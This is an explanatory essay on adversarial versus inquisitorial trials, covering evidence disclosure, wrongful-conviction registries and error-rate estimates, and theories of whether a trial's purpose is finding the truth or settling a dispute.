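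Damaška shares the worry about judges who read the file, and adds another from the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who thought that judges get so used to seeing criminals that they lean against the accused before they know anything about the case. If Bentham was right, keeping the file from a judge would not be enough to make her neutral.

The objection to judge-led inquiry is therefore much stronger for questioning witnesses than for coaching them. A court that removes the hostile questioner protects honest witnesses but loses the person with the most reason to discover that one of them is mistaken. Damaška concluded that it would be "treacherous" to say definitively which way of questioning leads to the truth more often.

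### Evidence that nobody mentions

Frankel says that when a party withholds evidence, American courts often don't suspect anything is missing. Some lawyers also avoid learning too much. For example, a lawyer who must not knowingly use false evidence may prefer not to listen to a client's tape recordings of an important conversation.

As a new judge, Frankel disliked being an umpire and often questioned witnesses himself. He came to think his interruptions did about as much harm as good, because an American judge views the case from "a peak of Olympian ignorance". A judge who questions witnesses may expose one side's secret without ever learning of the other's. He may also pursue an idea the lawyers have already investigated and dropped, and the jury may take his question as a hint about the verdict.

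Another federal judge, Charles Wyzanski, moved in the opposite direction. In one case he told the jury he thought the authorities had charged the wrong people, and the jury couldn't agree on a verdict. When another judge retried the case, the defendant was convicted. Wyzanski didn't claim he had been right. The two trials show that an active judge can greatly change the result, but not that the change is an improvement.

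Langbein's solution was to give the judge responsibility for investigating. Allen and his co-authors replied that a German civil court is bound by what the parties put forward, and Bohlander's experience largely supports them. He writes that a civil judge will almost never look for a document unless the written pleadings mention it or obviously raise the question. A judge who looked for one anyway might seem biased and face a motion for disqualification. Germany also had nothing like American pre-trial discovery, in which each side can demand documents from the other. Williston's damaging letter could therefore have stayed hidden in a German civil court too. In an American court today, the other side would have a good chance of getting it through discovery.

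Bohlander gives an example of how little a German civil court may inquire. A man whose new Mercedes was damaged in a collision sues for repairs costing 25,000 marks. He offers witnesses to prove that the defendant was driving and that he owned the car, but no evidence of the cost. The court calls none of his witnesses and dismisses the claim, because he could not win even if they were all telling the truth. In practice, appeal courts insist that the judge first warn the man's lawyer about the gap and more or less tell him how to fill it.

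Langbein's comparison doesn't show that judge-led civil courts find more of what the parties conceal. Continental criminal courts are a better example for critics of the adversarial process because they have a wider duty to inquire.

### A duty to disclose

Frankel later wrote that he had suggested reform of the adversary system, "not, for heaven's sake, abolition". His main proposal in 1975 was to keep partisan lawyers but stop them from hiding evidence. Unless a privilege such as confidentiality prevented it, a lawyer would have to:

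- tell the court and the other side about relevant evidence and witnesses that he didn't plan to use;
- prevent false or misleading statements by his client or witnesses, or report them if he couldn't;
- question witnesses so as to bring out the whole truth, including anything that qualified their earlier answers.

Frankel's rule would treat a lawyer as knowing whatever he should have learned through reasonable diligence, so he couldn't avoid it by not listening to the tapes. Frankel took some of the wording from an American securities regulation and argued that lawyers could meet a standard that already applied to their business clients. Under the rule, Williston would have had to reveal the letter unless a privilege covered it, and the cross-examiner would have had to ask how much wine the pedestrian drank.

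Frankel himself thought that the disclosure requirement might be "visionary or outrageous, or both". He wondered why clients would pay lawyers whose loyalty was divided, and whether the rule would sap an advocate's energy. The second worry is serious, because one of the main reasons for using partisans is that they are expected to search harder for evidence. Suppose the driver's lawyer is considering having the brakes inspected. Under the present rules, he can keep quiet if the inspection hurts his case by showing that the brakes were fine. Under Frankel's, he would have to report that result, so he might not order the inspection, and the court would learn nothing more about the brakes.

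The rule also depends on lawyers recognizing which evidence is relevant. Frankel mostly describes lawyers who know they are obscuring the truth. *The Adversarial Bias*, from the *Annual Review of Law and Social Science*, traces the "combat model" of lawyering partly to a less deliberate bias that comes with taking a side. A prosecutor convinced that the driver was drunk may honestly regard a failed brake inspection as irrelevant and leave it out.

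In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to disclose, on request, evidence that is favourable to the accused and material to guilt or punishment. The prosecutor still has to decide what counts as favourable and material, which is a reason to prefer rules that leave less to the lawyer's judgment. In *Adversary Excesses in the American Criminal Trial*, Van Kessel (1993) recommends full and open disclosure by the prosecution, and expects more from structural changes like this than from new ethical rules for lawyers.

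Disclosing evidence helps only if the defence lawyer reads it. A study of digital evidence platforms in felony cases in four Texas counties between 2018 and 2020 found that a substantial number of defence lawyers never opened the evidence the prosecution had disclosed, according to an abstract reprinted by National Affairs. Disclosure also does little to stop the other tactics lawyers use to win, such as a prosecutor coaching the pedestrian or a defence lawyer making her look unreliable.

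### Money and skill

If one side has much more money, the opponent may be unable to undo any of this damage, and in the economic models even genuine evidence can then mislead the court. Disclosure might reveal that a car manufacturer consulted ten experts before it found one who blamed the driver, but the driver would still need money to respond.

German civil procedure handles this problem better than it handles withheld evidence. The judge appoints a single expert, usually from a list kept by a chamber of commerce or a similar body, and the parties can suggest names but not choose. The party with the burden of proof must pay in advance and recovers the money if it wins. A poor claimant may still struggle to pay the advance, but the manufacturer can't overwhelm him by hiring more experts.

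Allen and his co-authors worried that court-appointed experts become "secret judges". Bohlander says he never felt he was giving away his power to decide, and that a judge who finds a report unconvincing can ask for a new one or appoint another expert. He also thinks experts work carefully because many depend on the courts for much of their income. But that dependence could tempt an expert to write what a particular judge wants to read.

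The judge's duty to warn parties about gaps in their cases helps those with weak lawyers. Bohlander thinks a large share of German lawyers couldn't conduct a case without such help, and complains that judges end up doing the lawyers' work. He tells of a judge who dismissed a claim after the crucial witness said he knew nothing about the matter. The appeal court reversed the decision because the judge should have asked the witness again, more thoroughly, whether he really knew nothing.

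Expensive partisan trials also affect defendants who never go to trial. Van Kessel argues that American criminal trials have become so long and complicated that the courts can't or won't provide them to most defendants. Courts rely instead on guilty pleas, which they and prosecutors obtain by threatening heavier punishment for defendants who insist on a trial. Cross-examination can't expose a mistaken witness in a case that ends in a guilty plea.

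Even so, Van Kessel would not adopt the continental criminal trial for serious cases, partly because it depends heavily on the presiding judge. That makes it risky in places that don't reliably select and keep independent, competent judges. To learn more at modest risk, he proposes trying central features of the continental trial in minor criminal cases before federal magistrates chosen on merit. Langbein (1997), in *Cultural Chauvinism in Comparative Law*, objects to a different argument against borrowing, that American culture rules out German-style civil procedure. He says this argument obscures the injustice and inefficiency of the American system.

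## Do adversarial or inquisitorial systems convict more innocent people?

Nobody knows which system convicts more innocent people, because researchers can count only the wrongful convictions that are later discovered. Several countries now have registries of these cases, but they are an unreliable test of the truth rationale, which holds that opposed partisans bring out the facts better than a neutral inquiry does. If that is right, and both kinds of court demand equally strong proof, adversarial courts should convict fewer innocent people.

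Suppose two countries each convict 100,000 people a year, including 2,000 who are innocent. The first country has lawyers who look for such cases and courts that readily reopen them, so it eventually discovers 5% of its mistakes, while the second discovers 0.5%. For each year of convictions, the first will record 100 exonerations and the second will record 10, although they make the same number of mistakes. If the second country convicted 4,000 innocent people instead, it would record 20 exonerations and still look more accurate than the first, despite making twice as many mistakes.

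### Why some countries find more of their mistakes

Even within one country, the likelihood that a wrongful conviction is discovered depends heavily on the sentence. Gross, O'Brien and colleagues (2014) report in *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death* that death sentences are less than 0.1% of American prison sentences but accounted for about 12% of known exonerations from 1989 to early 2012. They attribute much of this disparity to the far greater attention that lawyers and courts give to prisoners who face execution. An innocent person with a short sentence may prefer to serve it rather than contest the conviction.

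The number of known wrongful convictions also depends on whether anyone has the job of looking for them. Innocence organisations or special units in prosecutors' offices took part in 63% of American exonerations in 2024, according to Davis Vanguard's *Annual Report Reveals Trends in Exonerations, Misconduct, and Racial Disparities*. In continental Europe, a formal review body contributed to only 12 of the 144 exonerations described in *European exonerations* (Schneider, Geven and Schell-Leugers, 2026). Some countries also use DNA testing more than others to discover wrongful convictions. It has played a part in 17% of American exonerations since 1989, compared with 2 of the 15 known Dutch cases.

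Courts also apply different tests before they overturn a conviction, even among adversarial countries. Troy Davis was on death row in Georgia for killing a police officer when almost all the witnesses against him took back their testimony. A federal court decided that he had not proved his innocence by clear and convincing evidence, and Georgia executed him. The Canadian legal scholar Kent Roach thinks English courts would very likely have found the conviction unsafe and overturned it (*Justice for Some*, 2025).

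Differences in ordinary appeals also make exoneration counts harder to compare. In the Netherlands, three new judges review the whole case if either side appeals, whereas American appeal courts mostly check whether the trial court followed the rules. Toglia, Helm and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative perspectives on wrongful convictions*, report that appeal courts had given relief to only 14% of the first 200 Americans whom DNA evidence later cleared. The European Registry of Exonerations (EUREX) leaves out convictions overturned on ordinary appeal, so it excludes Amanda Knox, who spent almost four years in an Italian prison. A Dutch court can therefore correct a mistake at the second hearing without adding to the count, while a similar American mistake may survive the appeal and become an exoneration years later.

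### What the registries contain

The US National Registry of Exonerations had recorded 97 exonerations for 2025 by April 2026, the lowest total in any of its annual reports since 2013. Levy (2026), in *False or misleading forensic evidence remains a major factor*, quotes the report's warning that the figure will rise as the Registry learns of more cases. The 2024 total has already risen from 147 to 158. Local scandals can also change the national total a great deal. In 2022, 99 exonerations came from drug cases in one Illinois county, where a Chicago police sergeant and his officers had planted drugs and weapons on people.

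The search method can change a country's total even more. EUREX, which relies on newspapers, published judgments, documentaries and similar public sources, has found 11 exonerations in Spain. For *Wrongful convictions in Spain* (2025), Sánchez, Blanco-Velasco and colleagues searched the Spanish Supreme Court's review judgments from 1996 to 2022 and found 243 successful appeals by people who claimed to be innocent. Many concerned minor offences that newspapers would have had little reason to cover.

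The table adds a rate per million inhabitants, calculated from rounded current populations.

| Registry or study | What it counts | Cases | Per million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National Registry | Exonerations since 1989, after new evidence of innocence | 3,797 | 11 |
| England and Wales, in the UK registry | Convictions since 1970, overturned because of factual doubts about guilt | 420 | 7 |
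| Spain, Sánchez and colleagues | Final convictions overturned from 1996 to 2022 | 243 | 5 |
| Netherlands, EUREX | Final convictions since 1970, later overturned | 15 | 0.8 |
| Spain, EUREX | Final convictions since 1970, later overturned | 11 | 0.2 |

The United States has about fifty times as many known cases per person as Spain using the EUREX figure, and a little over twice as many using the Supreme Court figure. Neither comparison adjusts for the different periods covered or for how many people each country convicts.

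### An estimate for American death sentences

A better measure would be the share of convictions that are wrong. The American judge Antonin Scalia once put this share at 0.027% by dividing the known exonerations by all felony convictions. Gross and colleagues call this "silly" because nearly all the known exonerations were for murder or rape, while the total included crimes like burglary and tax evasion, where hardly anybody looks for mistakes.

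Their own estimate uses death sentences, the only convictions that lawyers and courts examine repeatedly. American courts sentenced 7,482 people to death between 1973 and 2004, and 117 of them, or 1.6%, were exonerated through proceedings that began before the end of that period. This figure understates the rate of wrongful convictions, because some prisoners had only just arrived on death row and others had been resentenced to life. Resentenced prisoners lost most of the attention from lawyers and courts, and were exonerated at about one eighth of the rate on death row.

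Gross and colleagues therefore estimated how many people would have been exonerated if everyone had stayed under threat of execution. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people sentenced to death, 20 are exonerated in the first ten years and 500 are moved to life sentences. In the next ten years, 10 of the 480 still on death row are exonerated, but only 1 of the 500 serving life is. The observed total is 31, or 3.1%. If all 980 had stayed on death row and been exonerated at the same rate as the 480, there would have been about 20 exonerations in the second decade instead of 11, for a total of about 40, or 4%.

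Gross and colleagues estimate that at least 4.1% of people sentenced to death are innocent. They consider this figure conservative because some innocent people are never exonerated, even on death row. The calculation assumes that prisoners who left death row were about as likely to be innocent as those who stayed. If courts tended to spare people whose guilt seemed doubtful, the true figure is higher. Some exonerated people may be guilty, which would make it lower.

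Almost all death sentences follow a jury trial, so this is about as close as anyone has come to measuring an error rate for the full adversarial trial. But it applies to an unusual group of murder cases, and about 95% of American felony convictions come from guilty pleas. Later research hasn't produced a general rate either. Toglia and colleagues give rates of about 1% to 5% for capital cases and about 11% in a few studies of specific contexts, such as cases with DNA evidence.

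Researchers cannot repeat the calculation in Europe because it has no death row. According to *Comparing Injustices*, an article in the *Albany Law Review*, the German jurist Eschelbach has published an estimate for his country, but a former president of Germany's Federal Court of Justice criticized his method. Comparing the American 4.1% with a continental rate would require a continental estimate that other lawyers accept.

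### The same causes in different proportions

Registries may be more useful for studying how mistakes happen. The next table shows how often each factor appears in the known cases. Many cases have several factors, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Factor | US registry | EUREX |
|---|---|---|
| Perjury or false accusation | 65% | 33% |
| Official misconduct | 62% | 17% |
| False or misleading forensic evidence | 29% | 25% |
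| Inadequate legal defence | 28% | not recorded |
| Mistaken identification | 27% | 24% |
| False confession | 13% | 35% |

The largest differences between the European and American cases are the least reliable. The founders of EUREX specialize in false confessions, and Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that they may have found more of those cases as a result. More than half of the EUREX cases are homicides, compared with 37% of the American ones, and police probably press hardest for a confession in a murder case. The public sources that EUREX uses seldom mention official misconduct, so its true share is almost certainly higher than 17%. EUREX also includes Ireland, a common-law country, and Italy, which has moved towards adversarial procedure, so it isn't a purely inquisitorial sample.

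Forensic errors and mistaken identifications appear in similar proportions on both sides of the Atlantic, which is evidence against the view that one kind of court is much better at catching them. Edmond and Vuille, whose study Toglia and colleagues quote, found that the adversarial courts of the United States and Australia and the inquisitorial courts of Switzerland had all failed to deal with deep problems in forensic evidence. Each system should have had some protection against these problems, since defence lawyers should have every reason to challenge a bad laboratory report, and judges who can appoint their own experts should depend less on such challenges.

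Neither registry has a separate category for tunnel vision, in which investigators fix on one suspect and discount evidence that points elsewhere. Tunnel vision probably contributes to several of the existing categories, since an officer who is sure of a suspect may press him for a confession or treat a hesitant witness as certain.

Weak defence work usually consists of things a lawyer failed to do, which leave little trace in public sources, so EUREX doesn't record it. The blank in the table therefore doesn't mean European defence lawyers do better. The truth rationale depends on an opponent who investigates, so the American figure of 28% matters more for it. *Adversary System and Wrongful Conviction* (2008), by the criminologist Marvin Zalman, presents evidence that the adversarial trial has contributed to wrongful convictions even when it operated lawfully.

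### Convictions without a trial

Many wrongful convictions follow guilty pleas, without a trial. Patience Frazier pleaded guilty to manslaughter in Nevada after prosecutors accused her of inducing an abortion with drugs. Testimony at a later hearing showed that nobody could say whether the baby had shown signs of life after birth, and an expert found no evidence that anything Frazier did had caused a stillbirth. The American registry lists an inadequate defence among the causes of her conviction. In Houston, over a four-year period, nearly 140 people cleared their names after laboratory tests showed that the substances they had were not illegal drugs. Scores of them had pleaded guilty before the results came back.

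In an adversarial system, the parties can agree to resolve a case without a trial. More than 90% of American criminal cases end in plea bargains, and about 70% to 80% of defendants in England and Wales plead guilty, while the Netherlands has no established system of guilty pleas. But inquisitorial countries also have procedures that avoid a full trial. Sánchez and colleagues cite a finding that 67% of reopened cases in Switzerland involved penal orders, a summary procedure for offences that carry up to six months in prison. They also want closer scrutiny of plea bargains in Spain.

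These cases provide little evidence about whether opposing sides or judges are better at finding facts at trial. But they suggest that a country's overall error rate may depend more on how it handles cases that don't get a full trial than on what happens in the few contested ones.

### Schiedam and Outreau

In 2000 somebody murdered a girl in a park in Schiedam, near Rotterdam. Police pressured a suspect heavily until he falsely confessed, then stopped looking seriously at other explanations. Every court that heard the case convicted him. He spent four years in prison before the real killer confessed and the killer's DNA matched traces from the scene.

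An official evaluation led by the prosecutor Frits Posthumus in 2005 found serious errors by the police and prosecutors. It also found that the court had not been properly informed of forensic scientists' doubts about whether the DNA evidence fitted the suspect. Dutch judges seldom question witnesses at the hearing, because the official file already contains their statements. Relying on the file in this way is a weakness, because a second panel of judges who read the same confession and the same incomplete account of the DNA can easily repeat the first panel's mistake.

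The Outreau case in northern France fits Fuller's fear of the investigating judge more closely. A young judge working alone investigated claims that a large group of adults had sexually abused children. Some of the abuse was real, but he also came to believe accusations against people who had nothing to do with it. The court convicted ten of the 17 people tried in 2004. Six appealed, and a Paris appeal court acquitted them all in 2005 after the chief accuser admitted in court that she had lied about them. Several of the innocent people had spent years in custody.

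In 2006, a French parliamentary inquiry criticized the investigating judge, as well as the prosecutors and other judges who should have checked his work, and recommended that several judges share such investigations. Questioning in open court helped to expose what a long official investigation had missed, which gives the truth rationale some support. But French procedure also provided that hearing, and the first trial had still convicted the six. The EUREX definition excludes them because they were acquitted on ordinary appeal, so the count leaves them out even though the case is one of Europe's most notorious judicial failures.

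### A receipt in Pennsylvania

A Pennsylvania jury convicted a man named Dennis of murder after three eyewitnesses identified him. He said he had been on a bus at the time and had seen a woman he knew. She remembered seeing him, but thought it had been later in the day. The prosecution had a receipt that supported Dennis's account of the time but didn't give it to the defence. Toglia and colleagues report that a federal appeals court ruled in his favour in 2016 because the receipt and other documents hadn't been disclosed. The jury had judged his alibi without some of the best evidence for it, though the ruling didn't establish that he was innocent.

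Dennis's lawyer had every reason to look for the receipt, but that doesn't help when the other side has the evidence and doesn't disclose it. A second trial doesn't necessarily help either. Pennsylvania juries convicted another man, Subramanyam Vedam, of murder in 1983 and again when he was retried for the same killing in 1988. He was in his sixties when the courts cleared him in 2025, after his legal team found mistakes in the state expert's analysis of the bullet wounds and evidence that undermined a key witness.

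In both Schiedam and the Pennsylvania cases, investigators or prosecutors had reached a conclusion, and the people who decided the case did not receive important evidence against it.

### What each side has borrowed

After Schiedam, the Netherlands introduced a "devil's advocate" into serious police investigations to challenge the leading theory. This brings some opposition into an official inquiry without giving the opposing parties control of the evidence. Dutch police also moved towards interviews that seek information rather than a confession, an approach England had pioneered in the 1990s. France passed a law in 2007 to have panels of judges investigate serious cases, then kept postponing it and eventually dropped the idea.

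Adversarial countries have moved towards official inquiry, at least after conviction. In England and Wales, the Criminal Cases Review Commission carries out its own investigations into claims of wrongful conviction and can send cases back to the courts. It acts much more like an investigating judge than a party's lawyer. Of the 420 known wrongful convictions in England and Wales, 260 were overturned after the Commission referred them. Norway, Canada and New Zealand have created similar bodies. The Commission has also missed innocent people, including Andy Malkinson, whose conviction was overturned in 2023 because of DNA evidence. In the United States, about 110 prosecutors' offices now have units that reinvestigate old convictions, which have contributed to more than 600 exonerations in the past decade.

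Roach calls the argument between the two traditions a "grass is greener" debate. In 1940 the German lawyer Max Hirschberg envied American cross-examination, while many reformers in common-law countries have looked to continental judges for a more serious search for the truth. Roach finds that the immediate causes of wrongful convictions are basically similar across countries, but the remedies differ more. According to a review quoted by its publisher, Temple University Press, C. Ronald Huff and Martin Killias conclude in their edited international collection *Wrongful Conviction* (2008) that the forces behind wrongful convictions affect both adversarial and inquisitorial systems.

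### What follows for the truth rationale

The known wrongful convictions neither confirm nor refute the claim that adversarial trials find the truth. They do show that neither a contest between opposing sides nor an official inquiry can be trusted to expose a false case. Most of the mistakes began before trial, with a confession, an identification or a laboratory report, and neither kind of court reliably caught them.

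One Dutch project suggests that it helps to have someone look for evidence on the convicted person's behalf. A court had convicted a man of murdering his neighbour, largely because his DNA was under her fingernail. He said she had scratched him two weeks earlier and repaired the nail with gel. Experts thought it unlikely that the DNA would have lasted that long and survived a fire. Researchers at Project Reasonable Doubt, in which students re-examine closed cases, put donor blood under volunteers' nails, covered them with gel and waited two weeks. They found the donor's DNA in six of eight samples. This didn't prove the man innocent, but it tested an explanation that the official inquiry had not. The students had no client, so the search needed someone who took his story seriously, but not necessarily a paid advocate.

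A fair comparison of error rates would need random samples of old convictions for the same crime from an adversarial country and an inquisitorial one, with stored biological evidence in both. Laboratories could test all the evidence, whether or not the convicted person had claimed to be innocent, which would remove most of the difference in how often each country discovers its wrongful convictions. Even this would cover only crimes that leave useful DNA, and it would miss the guilty people whom each system acquits.

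## Is the purpose of a trial to find the truth or to settle a dispute?

Judging trials by how many wrongful convictions they produce assumes that their purpose is to find out what happened. If they have a different purpose, an inaccurate verdict may not be a failure. A coin toss can't show who caused a crash, but it can quickly and cheaply end an argument about who should pay for it. A defender of the adversarial process could therefore concede that a judge-led inquiry finds more facts, but argue that finding facts isn't a trial's main purpose.

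### Two kinds of state

In *The Faces of Justice and State Authority* (1986), Damaška connects the purpose of a trial to the purpose of government. He describes two extremes. A reactive state only provides a framework in which people pursue their own goals, so its courts exist to resolve their conflicts. An activist state has a theory of the good life and a programme to achieve it, which its courts help carry out.

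According to *The Importance of Structures and Ideologies for the Administration of Justice*, von Mehren's 1987 review of Damaška's book, a court that resolves conflicts lets the parties decide which facts are in dispute and how to prove them, while the judge makes sure the contest is fair. Damaška calls this process "indifferent to how it actually was", because the reactive state values its citizens' autonomy above the truth.

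A court that carries out policy can't leave fact-finding to the parties, since they may have no interest in the policy. Officials control the inquiry, though the official who investigates need not be the one who decides the case. An activist state readily corrects a judgment that is wrong in substance but is very reluctant to change an accurate one just because someone broke the rules of procedure.

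Damaška also sorts courts by whether they rely on a hierarchy of professional officials or on lay people with roughly equal authority, which gives four combinations. He doesn't simply match adversarial countries with the reactive state. Soviet criminal courts were strongly activist, but he places continental civil courts among those that resolve conflicts. This fits Bohlander's account of German civil judges, who almost never look for facts that the parties haven't raised. American federal judges carry out policy when they take over managing a prison or a school system. A single country can therefore have trials with different purposes.

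Von Mehren objects that some aims, such as speed, influence every legal system, whatever the state is like. In the 1970s, Germany changed its civil procedure so that a court could refuse material that a party had submitted late through gross negligence, if hearing it would delay the case. The appeal court can't hear that material either. A German court may therefore knowingly decide a case on incomplete evidence, for reasons that have little to do with either of Damaška's two purposes.

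### When both sides agree on a falsehood

Two invented cases show where settling a dispute seems to be enough. In the first, a bakery sues a builder for finishing its kitchen late. Their contract sets a penalty for each week of delay. The builder was five weeks late, but both sides tell the court it was four, because proving the exact date would cost more than the extra week's penalty. They disagree only about whether the penalty clause is valid.

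A court that aims to settle disputes will accept the four weeks and rule on the clause. Its judgment then rests on a false claim, but few people would call this a failure, since the bakery only gave up money it was entitled to give up. The agreement looks worse if the two sides chose four weeks because the builder's insurer doesn't cover longer delays. They have then settled their dispute at the expense of the insurer, which isn't in court.

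In the second case, a father confesses to a murder that his son committed. The prosecution believes him, and both sides agree in court that he fired the gun. Since nobody disputes this, a court that only resolves conflicts has no reason to investigate, so it convicts an innocent man and the killer goes free. Or suppose the right man is on trial and the killing was deliberate, but the prosecution wants to avoid a long trial. It agrees to say the gun went off by accident, and the defendant accepts a conviction for manslaughter. Both sides are satisfied, but the state hasn't enforced its law against murder.

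Most people would probably object to both results, which suggests a murder trial has to do more than end a disagreement between the prosecution and the accused. Continental countries made a similar distinction when they refused to give the parties full control of criminal cases. Common-law countries are less consistent, since guilty pleas replace most of their criminal trials.

### Thibaut and Walker's theory of procedure

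Thibaut and Walker took up the question during a debate about science. In the 1960s and 1970s, American reformers proposed a "science court" that would rule on disputed scientific facts relevant to public policy, and they disagreed about whether its hearings should resemble a trial. In "A Theory of Procedure" (1978), Thibaut and Walker argued that they should not, and offered a general way of matching procedures to disputes. Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, sets out their argument, which runs roughly as follows:

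1. In some disputes, everyone gains from the right answer and everyone loses from the wrong one. Thibaut and Walker call these cognitive conflicts, and their model is scientific inquiry.
2. In other disputes, whatever is better for one party is worse for the other. They call these conflicts of interest, and include civil and criminal litigation, even when the dispute is about who committed a crime.
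3. A cognitive conflict calls for truth. A neutral decision-maker should control the inquiry, because one person following a single strategy is more likely to find the relevant information.
4. A conflict of interest calls for justice, meaning a fair division of gains and losses that the court reaches by a fair process. The parties should control the evidence, because each can then present his own circumstances in full, and people see a result as fairer when they had a chance to influence it.
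5. Scientific disputes should therefore go to an inquisitorial body and legal disputes to an adversarial court.

They made an exception for rare disputes of both kinds, which would go through two stages, one for truth and one for justice.

Thibaut and Walker defend the adversarial process mainly as fair. In "A Theory of Procedure" (1978), they accept that evidence from self-interested parties may be biased, and they recommend an inquisitorial procedure where truth matters most. People who argue that the adversarial process is good at finding the truth sometimes rely on Thibaut and Walker's experiments, but the 1978 theory contradicts that view.

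The theory relies on too quick an inference from what the parties want to what the court should look for. The reckless driver wants the court to find that somebody else was at the wheel, and the prosecution wants the opposite, but whether he was driving doesn't depend on what either side wants. The court should be careful with each side's evidence because their interests are opposed, but it is no less important to find out who was driving.

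Thibaut and Walker put truth second in legal cases because, they argue, scientific findings guide future conduct, whereas the facts found in court generally stop mattering once the court has divided the gains and losses. That is true enough of the bakery, but much less true of a murder, where a mistake can leave the killer free, or of a lawsuit over a drug that may be making other patients ill. Thibaut and Walker could put cases like these in their mixed category, but then mixed cases would not be rare.

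### What people think trials are for

Sevier, a law professor, has tested whether the public sees trials the way the theory does. His participants gave their impressions of court procedures, so the results can't show which procedure finds more facts. The results matter more if the purpose of a trial is to settle disputes, because a trial's success then depends partly on whether people are willing to accept the decision.

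Sevier (2014), in *The Truth-Justice Tradeoff*, reported two studies. In the first, people thought the adversarial system produced more justice than truth, and the inquisitorial system more truth than justice. They also rated the adversarial system higher than the inquisitorial system on justice and lower on truth. In the second, people's ratings of the adversarial system for both truth and justice depended heavily on who won, while their ratings of the inquisitorial system did not.

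The second finding is a problem for anyone who defends adversarial trials as a way of settling disputes. The losers' acceptance of a judgment matters most, because winners seldom need persuading, but the losers probably gave the adversarial system its lower ratings.

In 2020, Sevier proposed replacing Thibaut and Walker's two categories with a scale, which he calls relationality. Questions of plain fact, such as who was driving, are at the low end. Questions that require comparing someone's conduct with what others would have done, such as whether the driver was careful enough, are at the high end. Sevier tested the idea in three studies with Americans recruited online.

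The 300 participants in the first study read about a man accused of injuring a child with his car on a rainy night. In one version he denied being the driver, and in the other he denied being careless. Some participants read about the stage where the court decides whether he is responsible, and others about the stage where it decides his punishment or what he must pay. They then rated from 1 to 7 how much the proceeding aimed at truth and how much it aimed at justice.

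| What participants read about | Truth | Justice |
|---|---|---|
| Who was driving (both stages) | 5.10 | 5.12 |
| Whether he was careful enough (both stages) | 4.51 | 5.46 |
| Deciding responsibility (both versions) | 5.46 | 4.91 |
| Deciding punishment or payment (both versions) | 4.14 | 5.69 |

People thought truth mattered more when the driver's identity was in doubt. The average ratings for truth and justice in that version were almost identical, although Sevier writes that the public sees such cases as "far more concerned" with truth than with justice. Those averages include participants who read only about payment, which probably lowered the rating for truth. The stage of the trial made a larger difference than the kind of dispute.

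In the second study, 198 people read about a patient suing a drug company, in either an adversarial or an inquisitorial court. They gave the inquisitorial court a higher average rating for truth (5.1 against 4.6) and the adversarial court a much higher one for justice (5.1 against 3.7). They were equally willing to accept either court's decisions (about 5.0 for both).

The gap in justice may be partly due to how Sevier described the inquisitorial court. In that description, the judge called and questioned every witness, and the parties could ask only minor clarifying questions. Real continental lawyers usually do more. The participants were also American, and Sevier cites a 2003 study by Anderson and Otto in which Dutch participants thought the inquisitorial system was fairer.

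The third study asked 339 people which procedure they would prefer for the injured child's case. They tended to choose the inquisitorial procedure when the question was who had been driving, and the adversarial one when the question was whether the driver had been careful enough. Sevier concludes that people accept a court more readily when its procedure suits the dispute, and that some cases may be better suited to an inquisitorial procedure. However, people who choose a procedure in advance may not accept its decision after losing.

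It would also be hard to match a procedure to each dispute, because many trials involve both kinds of question. Sevier describes *Churukian v. LaGest* (1959), a Michigan case about a collision at a misty junction. The court had to consider visibility, speed and the width of the road. But one judge wrote that the ultimate question, whether the other car had been an immediate hazard when Mary Churukian drove across, was "a matter of human judgment". To use an inquisitor for the facts and advocates for the judgment, the court would have had to divide the trial in two.

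### Can a court be just without the truth?

A court can hardly settle a dispute justly if it gets the facts wrong. Thibaut and Walker count a fair division of gains and losses as part of justice, but the division won't be fair if the court makes the wrong driver pay for a crash. *Criminal Trials and Truth* (Law-Smith, 2026) quotes the philosopher Susan Haack, who thinks that convicting an innocent person or acquitting a guilty one is a substantive injustice, even if the laws are just and justly administered.

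In *Bargaining and Compromise*, Luban (1985) raises a similar worry about agreements that end a conflict in "morally disquieting ways", for instance because they are lopsided. A tenant who urgently needs money might accept a tenth of what her landlord owes her, which would end the dispute without settling it justly.

According to what Law-Smith calls the epistemic account, the only purpose of a criminal trial is to determine whether the accused committed the crime. Few people now defend this view in its pure form, though the legal philosopher Larry Laudan comes close when he describes the trial as "first and foremost an epistemic engine".

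The account fits badly with rules that keep reliable evidence out of court. In *R v. Le*, Canadian police found a man with an illegal gun, drugs and cash. Nobody doubted that he had them, but the officers had violated his constitutional right against arbitrary detention. The Supreme Court of Canada excluded the evidence and acquitted him. Courts may also stop a case because of unreasonable delay, whether or not the accused is guilty.

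Some rules that seem to obstruct the truth may serve it indirectly. The legal scholar John Jackson argues that the ban on trying someone twice for the same crime gives the police a reason to investigate thoroughly the first time. Excluding confessions that the police obtained by force may also serve the truth, because such confessions can be unreliable. But courts generally exclude them even when other evidence confirms them, and may exclude a murder weapon that the police found without a warrant, although the lack of a warrant doesn't make the weapon less reliable as evidence.

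Bentham wanted to stop excluding evidence altogether. Law-Smith sets this proposal aside partly because he wants to explain trials as they are, but that doesn't answer someone who thinks trials should change. His better answer is the example of a state that secretly convicts and punishes a guilty person without a trial. The state has the facts right, but people would still be outraged. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson makes a related point with the example of a court that decides its verdict by flipping a coin and happens to be correct.

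These examples show that accuracy isn't enough, but they don't show that the purpose of a trial is to settle disputes. Settling a dispute isn't enough either, since a coin toss can do that. And when the Canadian court acquitted Le, it was enforcing a limit on what the state may do to people, not resolving a disagreement about whether he had the gun.

### Accuracy as one aim under constraints

A more plausible view is that courts should try to find the truth, but only within certain limits. The philosopher Alvin Goldman, for example, calls finding the truth the "overarching goal" of the system and treats the ban on improper police methods as a side constraint. The legal theorist Robert Summers instead counts the values of a good process among the aims of the trial.

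Law-Smith finds problems with both versions. People often defend excluding evidence by saying that it deters police misconduct, but then courts should stop excluding evidence if doing so doesn't deter anyone. The state could also discipline the officers separately and still use the gun. If the trial instead has several aims of its own, courts need a way to weigh them against each other. Goldman admits this is difficult and doesn't try to solve it.

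Law-Smith proposes that a criminal trial makes the state justify, in public, using its power against a particular person. To do that, the state has to prove the person's guilt and respect his rights. On this view, the verdict in *R v. Le* was correct because the state had failed to justify a conviction. The proposal describes well what was wrong with the secret trial and the coin toss, but a court still has to weigh whether a small irregularity in a search is serious enough to prevent a conviction.

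Law-Smith's account also explains less about cases that the parties resolve by agreement. Law-Smith considers it essential to establish guilt at trial when the accused maintains his innocence, but the father who takes the blame for his son doesn't claim to be innocent. His conviction is wrong simply because he didn't commit the crime. Since Law-Smith is concerned with the state's power to punish, his account doesn't apply to the bakery's claim.

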